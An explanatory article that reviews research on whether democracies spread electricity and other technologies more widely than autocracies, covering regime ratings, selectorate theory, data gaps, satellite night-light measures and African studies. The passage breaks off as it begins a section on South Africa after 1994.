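# Do democracies spread the benefits of new technologies more widely than autocracies?

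## The claim and how it can be tested

Electricity, telephones, vaccines and the internet each began in a few places and spread unevenly to most of the world over years or decades. Some countries connected nearly every household within a generation while others still haven't, and within most countries the towns and the rich went first. Political scientists and economists have long tried to work out how much of this unevenness comes from regime type, meaning whether a country is a democracy or an autocracy, or where it lies on the scale between them. A country is a democracy if it chooses its rulers in competitive elections with a broad franchise, and an autocracy otherwise. Many people assume that democracies bring new technologies to more of their citizens, because they expect that a government that has to win elections cannot neglect most voters for long.

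The claim combines three questions, and a country may do well on one and badly on another. The first is whether the share of people who have or use a technology rises faster in democracies. The second is how the use and benefits are divided between rich and poor, town and country, ethnic groups, or households and industry. Two countries where half of all homes have electricity have the same adoption rate, even if one has connected every city home and no village home while the other has connected half the homes in every area. The third is what a country passes on to other countries, such as surplus vaccines. A government that treats its own voters generously may have no reason to treat foreigners the same way.

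### How researchers rate regimes

Most studies in this literature measure democracy with one of two ratings. The older one, the Polity score, runs from -10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). According to *Democracy data* (Our World in Data, 2022), Polity's own researchers assign the scores from academic literature and news reports, and the series stops in 2018. Studies of COVID-19 vaccines must therefore use scores from before the pandemic or a different measure. The V-Dem index, from the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg, runs from 0 to 1 and reaches back to 1789. Country experts answer detailed questions, and a statistical model turns their answers into a score with a margin of error. Since 1900, five or more experts have usually rated each characteristic of each country in each year. They judge whether elections are free, fair and recurring, whether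 everyone may vote, whether parties can form and compete, and whether speech, the press and civil society are free enough for real electoral competition.

Democracy ratings agree about clear cases such as Norway and North Korea, but countries in the middle of the scale are harder to sort into democracies and autocracies. By convention, a country counts as a democracy at 6 or higher on Polity and above 0.5 on V-Dem, a line that its own proponents call "admittedly arbitrary". *Re-examining thresholds of continuous democracy measures* (Kasuya and Mori, 2021) compared both scales with three yes-or-no classifications that spell out what a country must do to qualify. The best-matching cut-offs were lower, at 5 on Polity and 0.39 on V-Dem. A country between 0.39 and 0.5 on V-Dem is therefore a democracy by one defensible standard and an autocracy by another. The paper also cites an earlier review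 that found 18 other cut-offs in use for Polity alone.

The choice can change a result substantially because some of the countries near the line are very large. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, but allowing for error around the line, the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. It classes India as an electoral autocracy, a country that holds multiparty elections which fall short of free and fair. *Who Gets Public Goods?* (Min, 2008), a conference draft on electrification, treated India as the world's most populous democracy. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for about 1.4 billion of that drop. Any average that weights countries by population will therefore depend heavily on how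 India is classed. A yes-or-no rating also counts a slip from 0.51 to 0.49 as a change of regime, just as it would count a military coup.

Autocracies also differ from one another. Miller, in *Electoral Authoritarianism and Human Development*, found that autocracies with multiparty elections do better than those without them on infant mortality, literacy and other measures. Around two thirds of autocracies allowed such elections in the twenty years Miller looked back on. A study that pools these electoral autocracies with absolute monarchies and juntas will report an average that describes neither group well.

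### Why regime type might matter

The best-known explanation is based on how many people a ruler has to keep happy. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002), in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, start from the sizes of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the ruler, and the winning coalition (W) is the smallest group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate and the winning coalition is a large part of it. In an autocracy, the winning coalition is often a small circle of officers, party officials or relatives. The ruler can spend on private goods, which go only to chosen supporters, or on public goods, which benefit everyone.

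Suppose a ruler has a budget of 100 units, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth 3 units to every resident. With 10 supporters, the ruler can instead give each of them a private gift of 10. They prefer the gift, so a ruler who wants to stay in power provides it. With 50 supporters, the same budget buys gifts of only 2 each, so they prefer the public good. The switch comes at about 33 supporters, when each gift would be worth about 3. In general, with a budget R and a public good worth v to each person, supporters prefer the public good once their number, W, is larger than R/v.

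That condition does not depend on the number of residents. In a country of 1,000 people, the public good would create 3,000 units of benefit from 100 units of spending, and a ruler with 10 supporters would still hand out the gifts instead. On this theory, autocracies underprovide public goods even when the benefits to the country far exceed the cost, and even when their rulers are neither malicious nor incompetent.

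The size of the selectorate, the group of people eligible to join a ruler's coalition, also matters. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues put the chance of getting one at W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. If a ruler needs 10 supporters out of 1,000 eligible people, a defector has a one-in-a-hundred chance of still receiving gifts. The ruler can therefore spend less to keep supporters loyal and keep more of the budget.

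Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues accept that every real policy mixes private and public benefits, and the mix differs between technologies. A vaccination campaign protects even people who missed it. A government can run a power line to a loyal district and stop there, and a telephone subscription is mostly a private purchase. Their theory does have some small-scale support on electricity. In *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared Tanzanian districts by the number of votes needed to carry them. Districts with smaller winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road building, while those with larger ones got better access to health care and more electricity in homes. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone criticized the statistics behind the theory's cross-national tests in 2008. The theory's originators replied, according to the abstract, by conceding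 a point about how they had handled control variables but rejecting the claim that coalition size fails to predict public goods.

*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, extends the theory to rulers who fear revolution as well as rivals, which is especially relevant to the internet. Such a ruler may suppress public goods that help opponents organise, such as freedom of information, or may try to appease the population with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government's revenue comes from. The theory gives no reason to expect democracies to share more with foreigners, who belong to no ruler's winning coalition. If anything, a ruler who answers to millions of voters may be more reluctant to send scarce vaccine doses abroad.

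Baum and Lake (2001) reach a similar prediction in *The Invisible Hand of Democracy* by treating the state as a monopolist that sells public services. Such a state can restrict supply and profit from doing so, and democratic control limits how much it can do this. They tested the prediction across countries and over time, and reported that democracies provide markedly more public services and that provision changes soon after a change of regime.

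The theories so far concern how much a government provides, while the median-voter theory, which Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out in 1981, concerns who gets it. If five people earn 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, the average income is 6 but the middle earner makes 3. Suppose they vote on a tax that takes the same share of every income and pays the proceeds back in equal amounts. At a rate of 10 per cent, the middle earner pays 0.3 and receives 0.6, so a majority favours the tax. If only the person earning 20 could vote, there would be no tax. Incomes in real countries are lopsided in the same way, so extending the vote should shift money to poorer people.

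Democracy should shift money towards people in the middle, which may not help the poorest. According to Min's review, almost all theories predict more public goods under democracy, but they disagree about how those goods are distributed. Elected legislators may share out spending only among the districts in the governing alliance, in which case other districts may go without for as long as they stay in the minority. They may instead follow a norm that every district gets a project, which spreads the benefits widely.

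Amartya Sen, writing about famine, argued that a free press carries news from remote areas to the capital, so a democratic government learns of failures that an autocratic one may never hear about. Incumbents, meaning firms, workers or officials who gain from an older technology, may use politics to block its replacement. It is unclear whether elections give them more leverage, through lobbying and votes, or less.

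The main rival view is that all of this matters less than state capacity, a government's ability to carry out what it decides. Running wires to distant villages takes engineers, tax revenue and reliable officials, so an autocracy that has them may do better than a democracy without them. If this view is right, democracies that adopt new technologies quickly do so mainly because many of them also have capable states, and the link between elections and adoption should weaken once researchers hold capacity constant.

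### Why raw comparisons mislead

The simplest test is to compare average adoption in democracies and autocracies, but democracies also tend to be richer. Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, in *Income and Democracy*, call the link between income per head and democracy one of the most notable regularities in political economy, noting that the rich countries of the OECD are all democracies and many autocracies are poor. Rich countries also buy more telephones, so a gap in adoption may reflect wealth alone.

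The obvious remedy is to compare only countries with similar incomes, but this could leave out part of democracy's effect on technology. Colagrossi, Rossignoli and Maggioni, in *Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, pooled 188 studies and concluded that democracy raises economic growth. If so, some of its effect on technology comes through higher income. Technology may also affect whether a country is democratic. Sen, Maitra and Cameron (2023), in *A Comment on Jumping The Gun*, re-examined work by Hariri and Wingender, who found that fewer countries democratise in the years after repressive military technologies spread.

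Researchers have two standard ways to make the comparison fairer. Country fixed effects compare each country with itself over time, which removes the influence of permanent differences between countries, such as geography or colonial history, including unmeasured ones. Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. Suppose a country democratises and telephone adoption there rises from 40 to 60 per cent, while adoption in a similar country that stays autocratic rises from 35 to 50 per cent. The estimated effect of democracy is 5 percentage points, the gain of 20 minus the gain of 15. That estimate is right only if adoption would otherwise have risen by the same amount in both countries, which is doubtful if, for example, an economic crisis brought down the old regime.

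Fixed effects also have a drawback. A country that never changed regime, such as China or Norway in recent decades, contributes almost nothing to the estimate because there is no change to compare. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the countries that switched, and on the few years around each switch.

### Missing countries: Ross on democracy and the poor

*Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (Ross 2006) showed how much these choices matter. Ross studied infant and child deaths, which occur mostly among the poorest fifth of a population and so indicate whether public services reach the poor. Earlier work had found a clear advantage for democracy. For instance, *Democracy, Dictatorship, and Infant Mortality Revisited* (Navia and Zweifel 2003) reported lower infant mortality in democracies at every level of development. Ross puts the gap at 4.6 deaths per thousand.

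Ross found that these studies left out many countries, mostly autocracies, and that the missing autocracies were the ones that had done well. One well-known study used 1,417 of 4,126 possible observations.

| | 54 autocracies with fuller data | 26 autocracies with sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| Income per head, 2000 (dollars) | 3,198 | 5,984 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1970 | 206 | 161 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2000 | 125 | 85 |
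| Change, 1970–2000 | -39% | -47% |

Ross argues that successful autocracies report less because autocrats publish statistics mainly when an outside lender demands them. Zambia and Niger needed the International Monetary Fund and had to publish their data, while Cuba, Libya and Saudi Arabia could withhold theirs. Consistent with this, Ross found that years spent under an IMF programme predicted how much data a country produced, most strongly among the non-democracies.

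Ross then ran the tests again on all 168 states with more than 200,000 people, using statistical estimates to fill the gaps. In the original, incomplete data, a higher Polity score went with fewer child deaths, but the link disappeared when Ross added country fixed effects. Fixed effects tend to hide the effect of anything that changes slowly, as regimes do, so the method could have explained that result. But in the filled-in data there was no reliable link even without fixed effects, though 18 per cent of those data are estimates. Across 15 versions of the test, the Polity score was statistically significant once, about what chance would produce. If that one result is right, a move from full autocracy to full democracy would cut child deaths by about 0.2 per thousand a year, when the worldwide trend was already cutting them by two.

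Democracies did spend more on health and education. Ross suggests the money went to middle- and upper-income families, who moved from private clinics to subsidised public ones while the poor gained little. This pattern illustrates the weak point of the median-voter theory.

Later studies have challenged Ross's conclusion. Martel García (2014) replicated the study and concluded the opposite in *Democracy is good for the poor*. Ho, Mabeu and Pongou (2026), in *Democracy Reduces Inequality*, compared children within the same families in Africa between 1960 and 2016 and found that democratisation narrowed the gap in infant deaths, with the more vulnerable infants gaining most. Ramos, Flores and Ross (2024), in *Where has democracy helped the poor*, estimated the effect country by country and found that child deaths fell after democratisation in 21 countries, rose in 8 and showed no measurable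 change in 32. Transitions usually helped in Europe, helped or made no difference in Africa and Asia, and made no difference or did harm in Latin America. Common explanations for why democracy works in some places and fails in others did not account for this variation. The average effect can be near zero even when effects in particular countries are large, which fits the African findings of Ho and colleagues better than the claim that democracy does not help.

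### False figures: Martinez on night lights

Ross thought false reporting was unlikely to explain the child-mortality results, because international agencies check government figures against independent surveys. There is no equally reliable check on GDP, the measure of total output that researchers use to calculate income per head. National statistical agencies produce it, and the governments that control them want it to look good. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared reported GDP with satellite records of night-time light, which tracks economic activity and is hard for governments to fake.

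Martinez asked whether the same growth in night-time light goes with more growth in reported GDP under autocracy than under democracy. This is a slightly unusual difference-in-differences design because it compares how two measures move together in each kind of regime. Across 184 countries between 1992 and 2013, reported GDP did grow more under autocracy for the same growth in light, and autocracies appear to overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent. In the example given by the Becker Friedman Institute, true growth of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7 per cent. After twenty years, reported GDP would be some 15 per cent too high. Martinez told the Harris School of Public Policy that democracies make up five of the twenty fastest-growing economies in the official figures and ten after correction.

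Autocracies might wire up homes at a different rate as they grow, which would make light and output diverge without anyone lying. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez 2017, an earlier draft) tested for this and found that differences in access to electricity could not account for the gap. The gap was also larger when governments had more reason to cheat, in years of weak growth and in the year before an election. Among poor countries, it appeared only once they had become too rich to qualify for aid and no longer benefited from looking poor. It showed up in investment and government spending, which rest on the state's own figures, but not in exports and imports, which trading partners also record.

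These faults can bias studies of technology either for or against democracy. Leaving out successful autocracies makes democracies look better by comparison. Inflated GDP has the same effect, because an autocracy that overstates its GDP will seem to have too few telephones for its income, and the regression will attribute the shortfall to its regime. But an autocracy that inflates its count of connected villages will look better than it should. Researchers studying electricity can avoid much of this problem because satellites can observe lights directly, even in countries that report nothing.

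## Electricity across countries

Private companies rarely take electricity to everyone. Lines to remote villages cost a lot and the villages buy little power, so utilities that must make a profit stay in towns. According to Min, no country has completed rural electrification without heavy government funding. In the United States during the Great Depression, nine in ten city dwellers had electricity, but only one in ten rural people did. Federal agencies then intervened, and the share of American farms with power rose from 12 per cent at the end of 1934 to about 40 per cent by 1943 and 90 per cent a decade later. The Soviet Union also relied on the state, under a national plan that Lenin promoted and that nearly doubled the country's power output by 1931.

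A democracy and a dictatorship each extended electricity widely once the government decided to. Cross-national studies try to find out which kind of government decides to do so more often. Income alone does not explain the differences in access. In 2000, Bolivia and Armenia had the same share of people in poverty, yet Armenia had universal access while fewer than two thirds of Bolivians had electricity. The Dominican Republic had less poverty than Jamaica and much less electricity. Politics may explain some of these gaps, but Armenia's regime in 2000 is a poor guide to who built its grid, because the country spent most of the twentieth century inside the Soviet Union.

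### Households against industry

Brown and Mobarak (2009), in *The Transforming Power of Democracy*, studied how democratisation affects the share of electricity that goes to households, relative to industry. Their data cover 733 country-years (one country in one year) from the 1970s to 1997. A government that comes to depend on elections should direct more electricity to homes, because households have votes and factories do not. Brown and Mobarak found that democratisation raised the household share by about 2 percentage points on average, and by about 4 points in the poorest quarter of countries.

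This evidence concerns only one kind of distribution. The household share of electricity can rise without any new connections. Suppose households use 30 units of electricity and industry uses 70. If a recession cuts industry to 50 units, the household share rises from 30 to 37.5 per cent, though no home has gained anything. This is a concern for a study of democratisation because economic crises often accompany the fall of an autocracy.

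The household share also measures units of electricity, not how many people use them. In a country that consumes 50 billion kilowatt-hours a year, connecting a million poor homes that each use 30 kilowatt-hours a month for lamps and a fan would add 0.36 billion kilowatt-hours a year and raise the household share by about 0.7 points. Thirty thousand rich homes that each add 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month of air conditioning would raise it just as much. A rise of 2 points could therefore come from nearly three million newly connected homes or from fewer than a hundred thousand rich ones. Cheaper tariffs for people who already have a connection would raise the share too, and an elected government has an obvious reason to offer them. *In Light of Democracy and Corruption* (2021) cites Brown and Mobarak as showing that democratisation leads to more electricity use in poorer countries, but the share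 can rise while use falls.

Brown and Mobarak discuss Saudi Arabia as the exception, an absolute monarchy where households still do well from the electricity supply. Heat and air conditioning must explain some of this, but oil probably explains more, since a ruler with large oil revenues can sell power to households at a low price without taxing anyone. The extended version of Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's theory allows for such a case, because a ruler who fears revolt may provide widely shared benefits to prevent unrest. The Saudi case does not overturn an average over hundreds of country-years, but it shows that a ruler with a small winning coalition may still provide for households when doing so is inexpensive.

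### From satellite images to an unlit population

It is hard to count how many people have electricity. For decades, India classed a village as electrified if it had a single connection used for any purpose. In 2004 the government began to require that at least 10 per cent of homes have power, and the official village rate promptly fell. The International Energy Agency, whose figures researchers cite most, assembled its estimates from dozens of such sources and covered only 76 countries. Household surveys are better, but Min (2015) points out in *Measuring Electricity from Space* that they exist for only some countries and seldom provide data below the national level.

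Min's alternative is to look for light. Only electricity can illuminate streets and buildings brightly enough for a satellite to detect, so steady outdoor light at night is good evidence that power has reached a place. The 2008 draft of the work sets out the procedure:

1. American weather satellites photograph the whole earth every night between about 20:00 and 21:30. For each year, analysts combine the images, leaving out those that cloud or glare has spoiled, and remove fires and other passing lights. The result is a map of steady light in cells of roughly one square kilometre, each with a brightness from 0 to 63.
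2. A separate map, LandScan, from the Oak Ridge National Laboratory, estimates how many people are in each cell. It spreads census counts across the land according to roads, slope and land cover. The version Min used does not draw on night lights, so the two maps are independent.
3. Min lays one map over the other and marks a cell as unlit if the satellite detects no light there and the cell holds at least 100 people.
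4. Min adds up the people in a country's unlit cells and divides by its total population. This gives the unlit population, the share of people living where satellites see no steady light at night.

India shows the arithmetic. The 2003 image divides the country into about 4 million cells, of which 55 per cent are dark. Most of the dark cells are empty or nearly so, but some 446,000 of them hold 100 people or more. Together these cells contain about 250 million people, roughly a fifth of the population. Min checked the method against the Indian power ministry's own count of villages without electricity in 2005:

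| State | People in unlit areas, by satellite | Villages without electricity, official |
|---|---|---|
| Uttar Pradesh | 37% | 42% |
| Bihar | 64% | 51% |
| Kerala | 3% | 3% |
| Tamil Nadu | 1% | 0% |

An estimated 1.1 billion people, or 18 per cent of the world's population, lived in areas that appeared unlit in satellite data in 2003. The proportion ranged from 0.3 per cent in the Western democracies and Japan to 36 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, with Asia at 24 per cent. Across the 76 countries on the International Energy Agency's list, the satellite and official figures correlate at 0.87, though they match poorly for a few countries, including China and Egypt.

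The rule about 100 people is the weakest step because it assumes that a given number of people produce about the same light everywhere. Min needed some cut-off because a hamlet with a few bulbs gives off too little light for the sensor, and without a cut-off every farmhouse in the world would count as lacking electricity. Min defends the assumption by noting that most countries use the same sodium street lamps. But a village with power in its homes and no street lamps still looks dark, while a village with a bright main road and unconnected homes looks lit. The second error seems to be the larger one in India, where the International Energy Agency counted 440 million people without electricity and Min counted 250 million. Min's explanation is that many people without electricity lived in towns and villages that already had power. The unlit population therefore measures how many people live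 in places that electricity has not reached, and is a much weaker measure of how many homes have a connection.

Some of the other errors matter less for comparing regimes. Light from cities spills into neighbouring cells and hides some dark settlements, but there is no reason to expect more spill under one regime than another. Gas flares at oil wells make parts of Nigeria, Algeria and Iran look better lit than they are. Many oil producers have been autocracies for most of their recent history, so flaring probably makes democracy's advantage look smaller than it is.

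### What years of democracy buy

A country's present regime is a poor guide to its grid, because a power line built in 1960 may still work in 2003. Min therefore counted the years each country had spent as a democracy between 1946 and 2002 and compared this with its unlit population in 2003. In countries that had been democracies throughout, about 2 per cent of people lived in unlit areas, though India was a conspicuous exception. Autocracies varied far more, from under 1 per cent in Egypt and Jordan to more than three quarters in Rwanda and Burundi.

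To hold other things constant, Min used a fractional logit model, a form of regression suited to shares because its predictions can never fall below 0 or rise above 1. The predicted unlit share is

share = e^z / (1 + e^z)

where z adds up the influences of democracy, income, population density and so on. With the full set of controls, each additional year of democracy lowers z by 0.018, so 57 years lower it by about 1.03. Take a country that would have 30 per cent of its people in the dark after 57 years of autocracy. The same country after 57 years of democracy would have about 13 per cent. Ten years of democracy would get it only to about 26 per cent, which is a reminder of how slowly this effect builds up, if it is an effect.

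Across the whole sample, Min estimates that the unlit share of the population is 14.6 percentage points lower after half a century of unbroken democracy than after half a century of unbroken autocracy. Without controls, the difference is 22.2 points. The smaller estimate is still large, since the average unlit share in autocracies is 21 per cent. An extra $1,000 of income per head goes with an unlit share 4.9 points lower, so half a century of democracy goes with about the same difference as an extra $3,000 a head. The result was similar in the poorer half of the world's countries.

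There are reasons to discount the figure somewhat. Min left out every country with less than 4 per cent of its people in unlit areas, because one image from 2003 cannot show when or how those countries became fully lit. That is a fair reason, but it selects the sample by outcome, and about a quarter of the fully lit countries were autocracies. When Min included them all, the estimate per year of democracy fell from 0.018 to 0.014, and in a version that controlled only for income and population density, it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

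A more basic problem is that the study compares different countries at one moment, so it cannot use country fixed effects. Min also concedes that the poorest democracies may be the most likely to collapse into autocracy. The surviving democracies would then have had better prospects to begin with, and the regression would overstate the effect of elections on their lighting.

Inflated GDP figures bias such comparisons against autocracies, but this is a smaller problem. Martinez's figures imply that twenty years of exaggeration would inflate GDP by about 15 per cent. Based on Min's own estimate for income, that would account for about a ninth of the gap between unbroken autocracy and unbroken democracy. Even forty years of exaggeration would account for less than a quarter of it.

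The 2008 draft's findings on who gets electricity were much less favourable to democracy. Min divided the world into larger squares, one degree of latitude by one of longitude, and sorted each country's people into quarters by the infant mortality, population density and economic output of the square they lived in. Areas with the lowest economic output were lit almost equally in democracies and autocracies, while the most productive areas were better lit in democracies. Areas with the highest infant mortality were only slightly better lit in democracies. This suggests that democracies were lighting more people but not doing much more for the poorest places.

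By the time the work became a book, *Power and the Vote* (2015), the estimate had fallen and the finding about the poor had reversed. The University of Michigan's *Democracy provides more electricity to world citizens* reports that democracies serve 10 per cent more of their citizens, after controlling for wealth, demographics and geography in nearly 150 countries, and that the advantage is greatest in poor rural areas. The book's two decades of images are a better basis for the claim than the single year used in the draft's regressions, but the reversal suggests that the finding about the poor depends more on method than the finding about the total does. The chapter that makes the cross-national case, *Democracy and Light*, also acknowledges that more than half of the 1.3 billion people then without electricity lived in democracies. India accounts for much of that figure.

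### Africa

Most of the countries with large unlit populations are in sub-Saharan Africa, and two studies cover only Africa. This avoids some of the contrasts that complicate global comparisons, such as that between Norway and Burundi.

Ahlborg, Boräng and colleagues (2015), in *Provision of electricity to African households*, pooled data on 44 African countries from 1996 to 2009 and found that democracy and institutional quality each had a positive, statistically significant effect on household electricity consumption per head. This is a better measure of what households receive than Brown and Mobarak's household share, which can rise simply because industry uses less. But it is still an average, so a country at 100 kilowatt-hours a head may have everyone using 100, or one person in ten using 1,000 and the rest using none. Pooling also mixes comparisons between countries with comparisons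 within the same country over time, so a country that has always been both more democratic and better supplied than others will strengthen the result even if neither caused the other.

*Rural electrification, electrification inequality and democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa* (Trotter, 2016) is the study that most directly addresses the gap between rural and urban access. It covers 46 countries from 1990 to 2010 and adds case studies of Ghana, Swaziland, Uganda, Senegal and Rwanda. Democracy was strongly associated with increases in rural electrification and with a narrowing gap between rural and urban rates. The association held under various political, economic and demographic controls and several model specifications. Contested elections with a strong opposition and institutions able to carry out policy each seemed to explain part of it. Countries that relied heavily on foreign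 aid or had a very large rural population tended to have more unequal access.

If the association is causal, it contradicts the 2008 finding that democracies do little extra for remote areas. The main doubt is about timing. Many African countries introduced multiparty elections in the early 1990s, and electrification advanced across much of the continent over the same two decades, so the two would correlate even if they were unconnected. Trotter's evidence is more persuasive than a bare trend because it compares how far and how fast rural access grew in different countries. But a government that opens up politically may also have just ended a war or won new lenders, and either could expand the power grid on its own.

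### Where corruption is high

In *Lighting the Poor*, Min (2015) uses the cross-national result to answer people who doubt that democracy can deliver where poverty is high and the state is weak. Boräng, Jagers and Povitkina tested this in *In Light of Democracy and Corruption*. They used Min's outcome, the share of people in unlit areas, and the same kind of regression, but let the effect of democracy vary with corruption.

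The argument is that elections give politicians a motive to provide electricity but do not ensure that the state can deliver it. Extending a grid requires officials who award contracts to competent builders, spend the money on the project and connect villages in a sensible order. Corrupt officials divert some of the money. Politicians may find it cheaper to buy votes from particular groups with favours than to serve everyone. Elected leaders also work to short timetables, and a power network takes longer than one term to build.

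The method adds a term to z that multiplies years of democracy by the level of corruption. As an invented example, suppose corruption runs from 0 to 10 and each year of democracy changes z by -0.03 + 0.005 × corruption. In a clean country, each democratic year lowers the unlit share, but at a corruption level of 6 the two parts cancel and further years make no difference. Boräng and colleagues found this general pattern. Democracy went with a smaller unlit population only where corruption was low, and where corruption was widespread, democratic experience was not correlated with electrification. Their 2016 working paper had reached the same conclusion. Their *Political determinants of electricity provision in small island developing states* (2016), which covers 34 countries, also found that democracy supported household electricity consumption when corruption was low.

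This does not necessarily contradict Min, since an average benefit of 10 or 15 points across all countries could combine a larger benefit in some with none in the rest. It does weaken the claim where it matters most, because the countries with the most people without electricity tend to be poor, and poor countries tend to have more corruption. However, few countries have both long democratic records and severe corruption, so the conclusion about them rests on few cases. And if decades of democracy themselves reduce corruption, some of the apparent benefit of clean government is an indirect benefit of democracy.

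*Greasing the Turbines?*, however, found that more corruption went with more access to electricity in Africa, though only in countries where getting a connection was difficult. It found no support for the idea that corruption worked by letting people steal power or by pushing firms into the shadow economy. A plausible way to reconcile this with Boräng and colleagues' finding is that the two concern different people. A bribe may get one customer past a slow and obstructive utility, while a corrupt ministry fails to build the line to the next district. Boräng and colleagues measure whether whole settlements are lit, so they would detect the missing line but not the customer's new connection.

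### A database that finds no effect

The clearest contrary result comes from Michaël Aklin, S. P. Harish and Johannes Urpelainen, who compiled new data to replace the World Bank's standard figures on access, which mixed observed values with simulated ones. According to ISEP, their energy policy research initiative, the Bank flagged the simulated values in its printed reports but not in its online databases, so researchers who downloaded the numbers could not easily tell them apart. Aklin and colleagues used censuses and other sources they considered reliable, and documented each figure. Their data give rural, urban and total rates of household electrification for 124 developing countries, going back to 1960 for many of them.

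*A global database of rural electrification*, a summary by the International Growth Centre, which funded the research, reports that richer countries have more homes connected, as expected. Some countries have connected more homes than their income would suggest, and high population density and urbanisation explain much of this. Democratic institutions and income from natural resources do not explain it. The data also show that the World Bank's method had substantially underestimated past progress, including in sub-Saharan Africa.

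This study measures adoption more directly than the other cross-national studies because it counts homes with electricity. But censuses are rare, so it has only 1,035 observations for 124 countries, an average of about eight each over half a century. Data this sparse can show which countries got ahead over the long run but may miss a burst of construction after a change of regime. The study did not find that democracy explains success, but this doesn't show that democracy makes no difference, since an effect of a few percentage points could easily go undetected.

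### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure four different things. Brown and Mobarak use the household share of electricity, Ahlborg and colleagues use consumption per head, and Aklin and colleagues use the share of homes connected. Min, like Boräng and colleagues, uses the share of people living in places that look dark in satellite images. These differences could explain much of the conflict between Min's findings and those of Aklin and colleagues. Politicians can take credit for bringing a line to a village even if most villagers can't afford a connection. If democracies are especially good at reaching villages but no better than other governments at connecting the homes inside them, satellite data will show an advantage for democracy that census data will not. India's figures of 250 million people in dark places and 440 million without electricity show how much the two measures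 can differ. But this explanation would support a smaller claim than advocates of democracy usually make, because a village can have street lighting while most of its homes have no electricity.

Boräng and colleagues disagree with Min because the studies treat corruption differently. Differences in measurement cannot explain the disagreement, since both use the same outcome.

The choice of other controls probably matters as well. Aklin and colleagues found urbanisation important, but Min's regressions do not include it. Connecting a family in a city costs far less than connecting one on a remote farm, so if countries with long democratic records are also more urban at the same income, part of Min's estimate reflects urbanisation rather than democracy. However, urbanisation may itself be partly a result of how a country has been governed, in which case controlling for it would hide some of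 democracy's effect. No regression on national data can fully settle this question, which seems to be the main source of disagreement between the two readings.

Aklin and colleagues find that population density helps countries to electrify, but Min found, unexpectedly, that denser countries had more people living without light. His finding held up when the most extreme countries were left out. The 100-person rule probably explains it. In a sparsely populated country, many families without electricity live in cells that hold fewer than 100 people, and the method never counts them as unlit. In a densely populated country, nearly all such families live in cells that are counted. Dense countries would therefore look darker, relative to sparse ones, than they are. This bias does not overturn the result on democracy, since Min controls for density.

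The effect of the period studied is harder to judge. Trotter's data begin in 1990 and cover one region, while Aklin and colleagues' data go back to 1960 and cover most of the developing world. Democracy may have helped in Africa after 1990 and made no difference elsewhere or earlier. The simplest test would be to repeat Trotter's analysis on the African countries in the newer database. The data also need care, because any study that used the World Bank's series for those years was partly analysing the output of a statistical model. The model fills gaps with smooth trends, which blurs the sudden changes that a study of democratisation looks for.

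The evidence suggests that long-lived democracies bring electricity to more places than autocracies of similar income. The advantage is perhaps 10 percentage points in satellite data. The stronger claim, that they connect more homes, has less support outside Africa, and the benefit seems to depend on an administration that can build what politicians promise.

### How many people still lack electricity

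The number of people without electricity worldwide has fallen quickly under both democracies and autocracies. The United Nations' *Tracking SDG7* (2019) put it at 1.2 billion in 2010 and 840 million in 2017. According to the United Nations' *Access to Electricity* (2021), some 668 million rural people lacked access in 2018, about 85 per cent of the total. Between 2010 and 2018, the share of people with access rose from about 70 to 80 per cent in rural areas and from 95 to 97 per cent in urban areas. In sub-Saharan Africa, the number without access barely changed between 2016 and 2018, as population growth had again caught up with new connections.

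The official figure for people without access to electricity was 733 million in 2020, and the 2023 edition of *Tracking SDG7* put it at 675 million for 2021. The Center for Political Studies' *New study finds more than one billion people worldwide live in energy poverty* (2024) compares the 733 million with an estimate of 1.18 billion "energy poor" people in 115 developing countries. This estimate comes from a newer version of the satellite method, which Min helped to develop. It uses images from almost 3,000 nights instead of one composite image for a year, and counts people as energy poor if their settlement is no brighter than similar uninhabited land nearby. These people may have an electricity connection but make no real use of it, because the supply keeps failing or they cannot afford the electricity.

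The satellite estimate for 2020 exceeds the official figure by about 450 million people. This gap matters for comparing regimes because governments can add connections faster than reliable power, so official access rates overstate the progress of governments that care most about the figure. The newer data also suggest that national politics only partly explains who is left out. In sub-Saharan Africa, home to 657 million of the energy poor, most of the variation is within countries, and it is related far more to population density, remoteness and rough terrain than to national wealth or generating capacity. Many unlit settlements are next to places already on the grid.

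## Electricity in South Africa, India and China

Comparisons within one country avoid some of the difficulties of cross-national work, because every district has the same national government, currency and statistical office. South Africa offers the cleanest such comparison. Under apartheid, the black majority could not vote in national elections. In 1994 about 19 million black South Africans gained the vote at once and elected the African National Congress (ANC), which had been banned until 1990 and promised "a better life for all". If gaining the vote brings people electricity, household access should have risen in the years that followed.

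### The new vote in South Africa

Kroth, Larcinese and Wehner tested this in South Africa in *A Better Life for All?* (2016). The whole country became democratic in the same year, so they could not compare democratic areas with undemocratic ones. But the share of residents who gained the vote varied widely, from a minority in some white towns to nearly everyone in the former "homelands", the rural territories that apartheid governments had set aside for black people. The researchers therefore compared 799 municipalities to see whether household electrification rose more between the 1996 and 2001 censuses where a larger share of residents had gained the vote.

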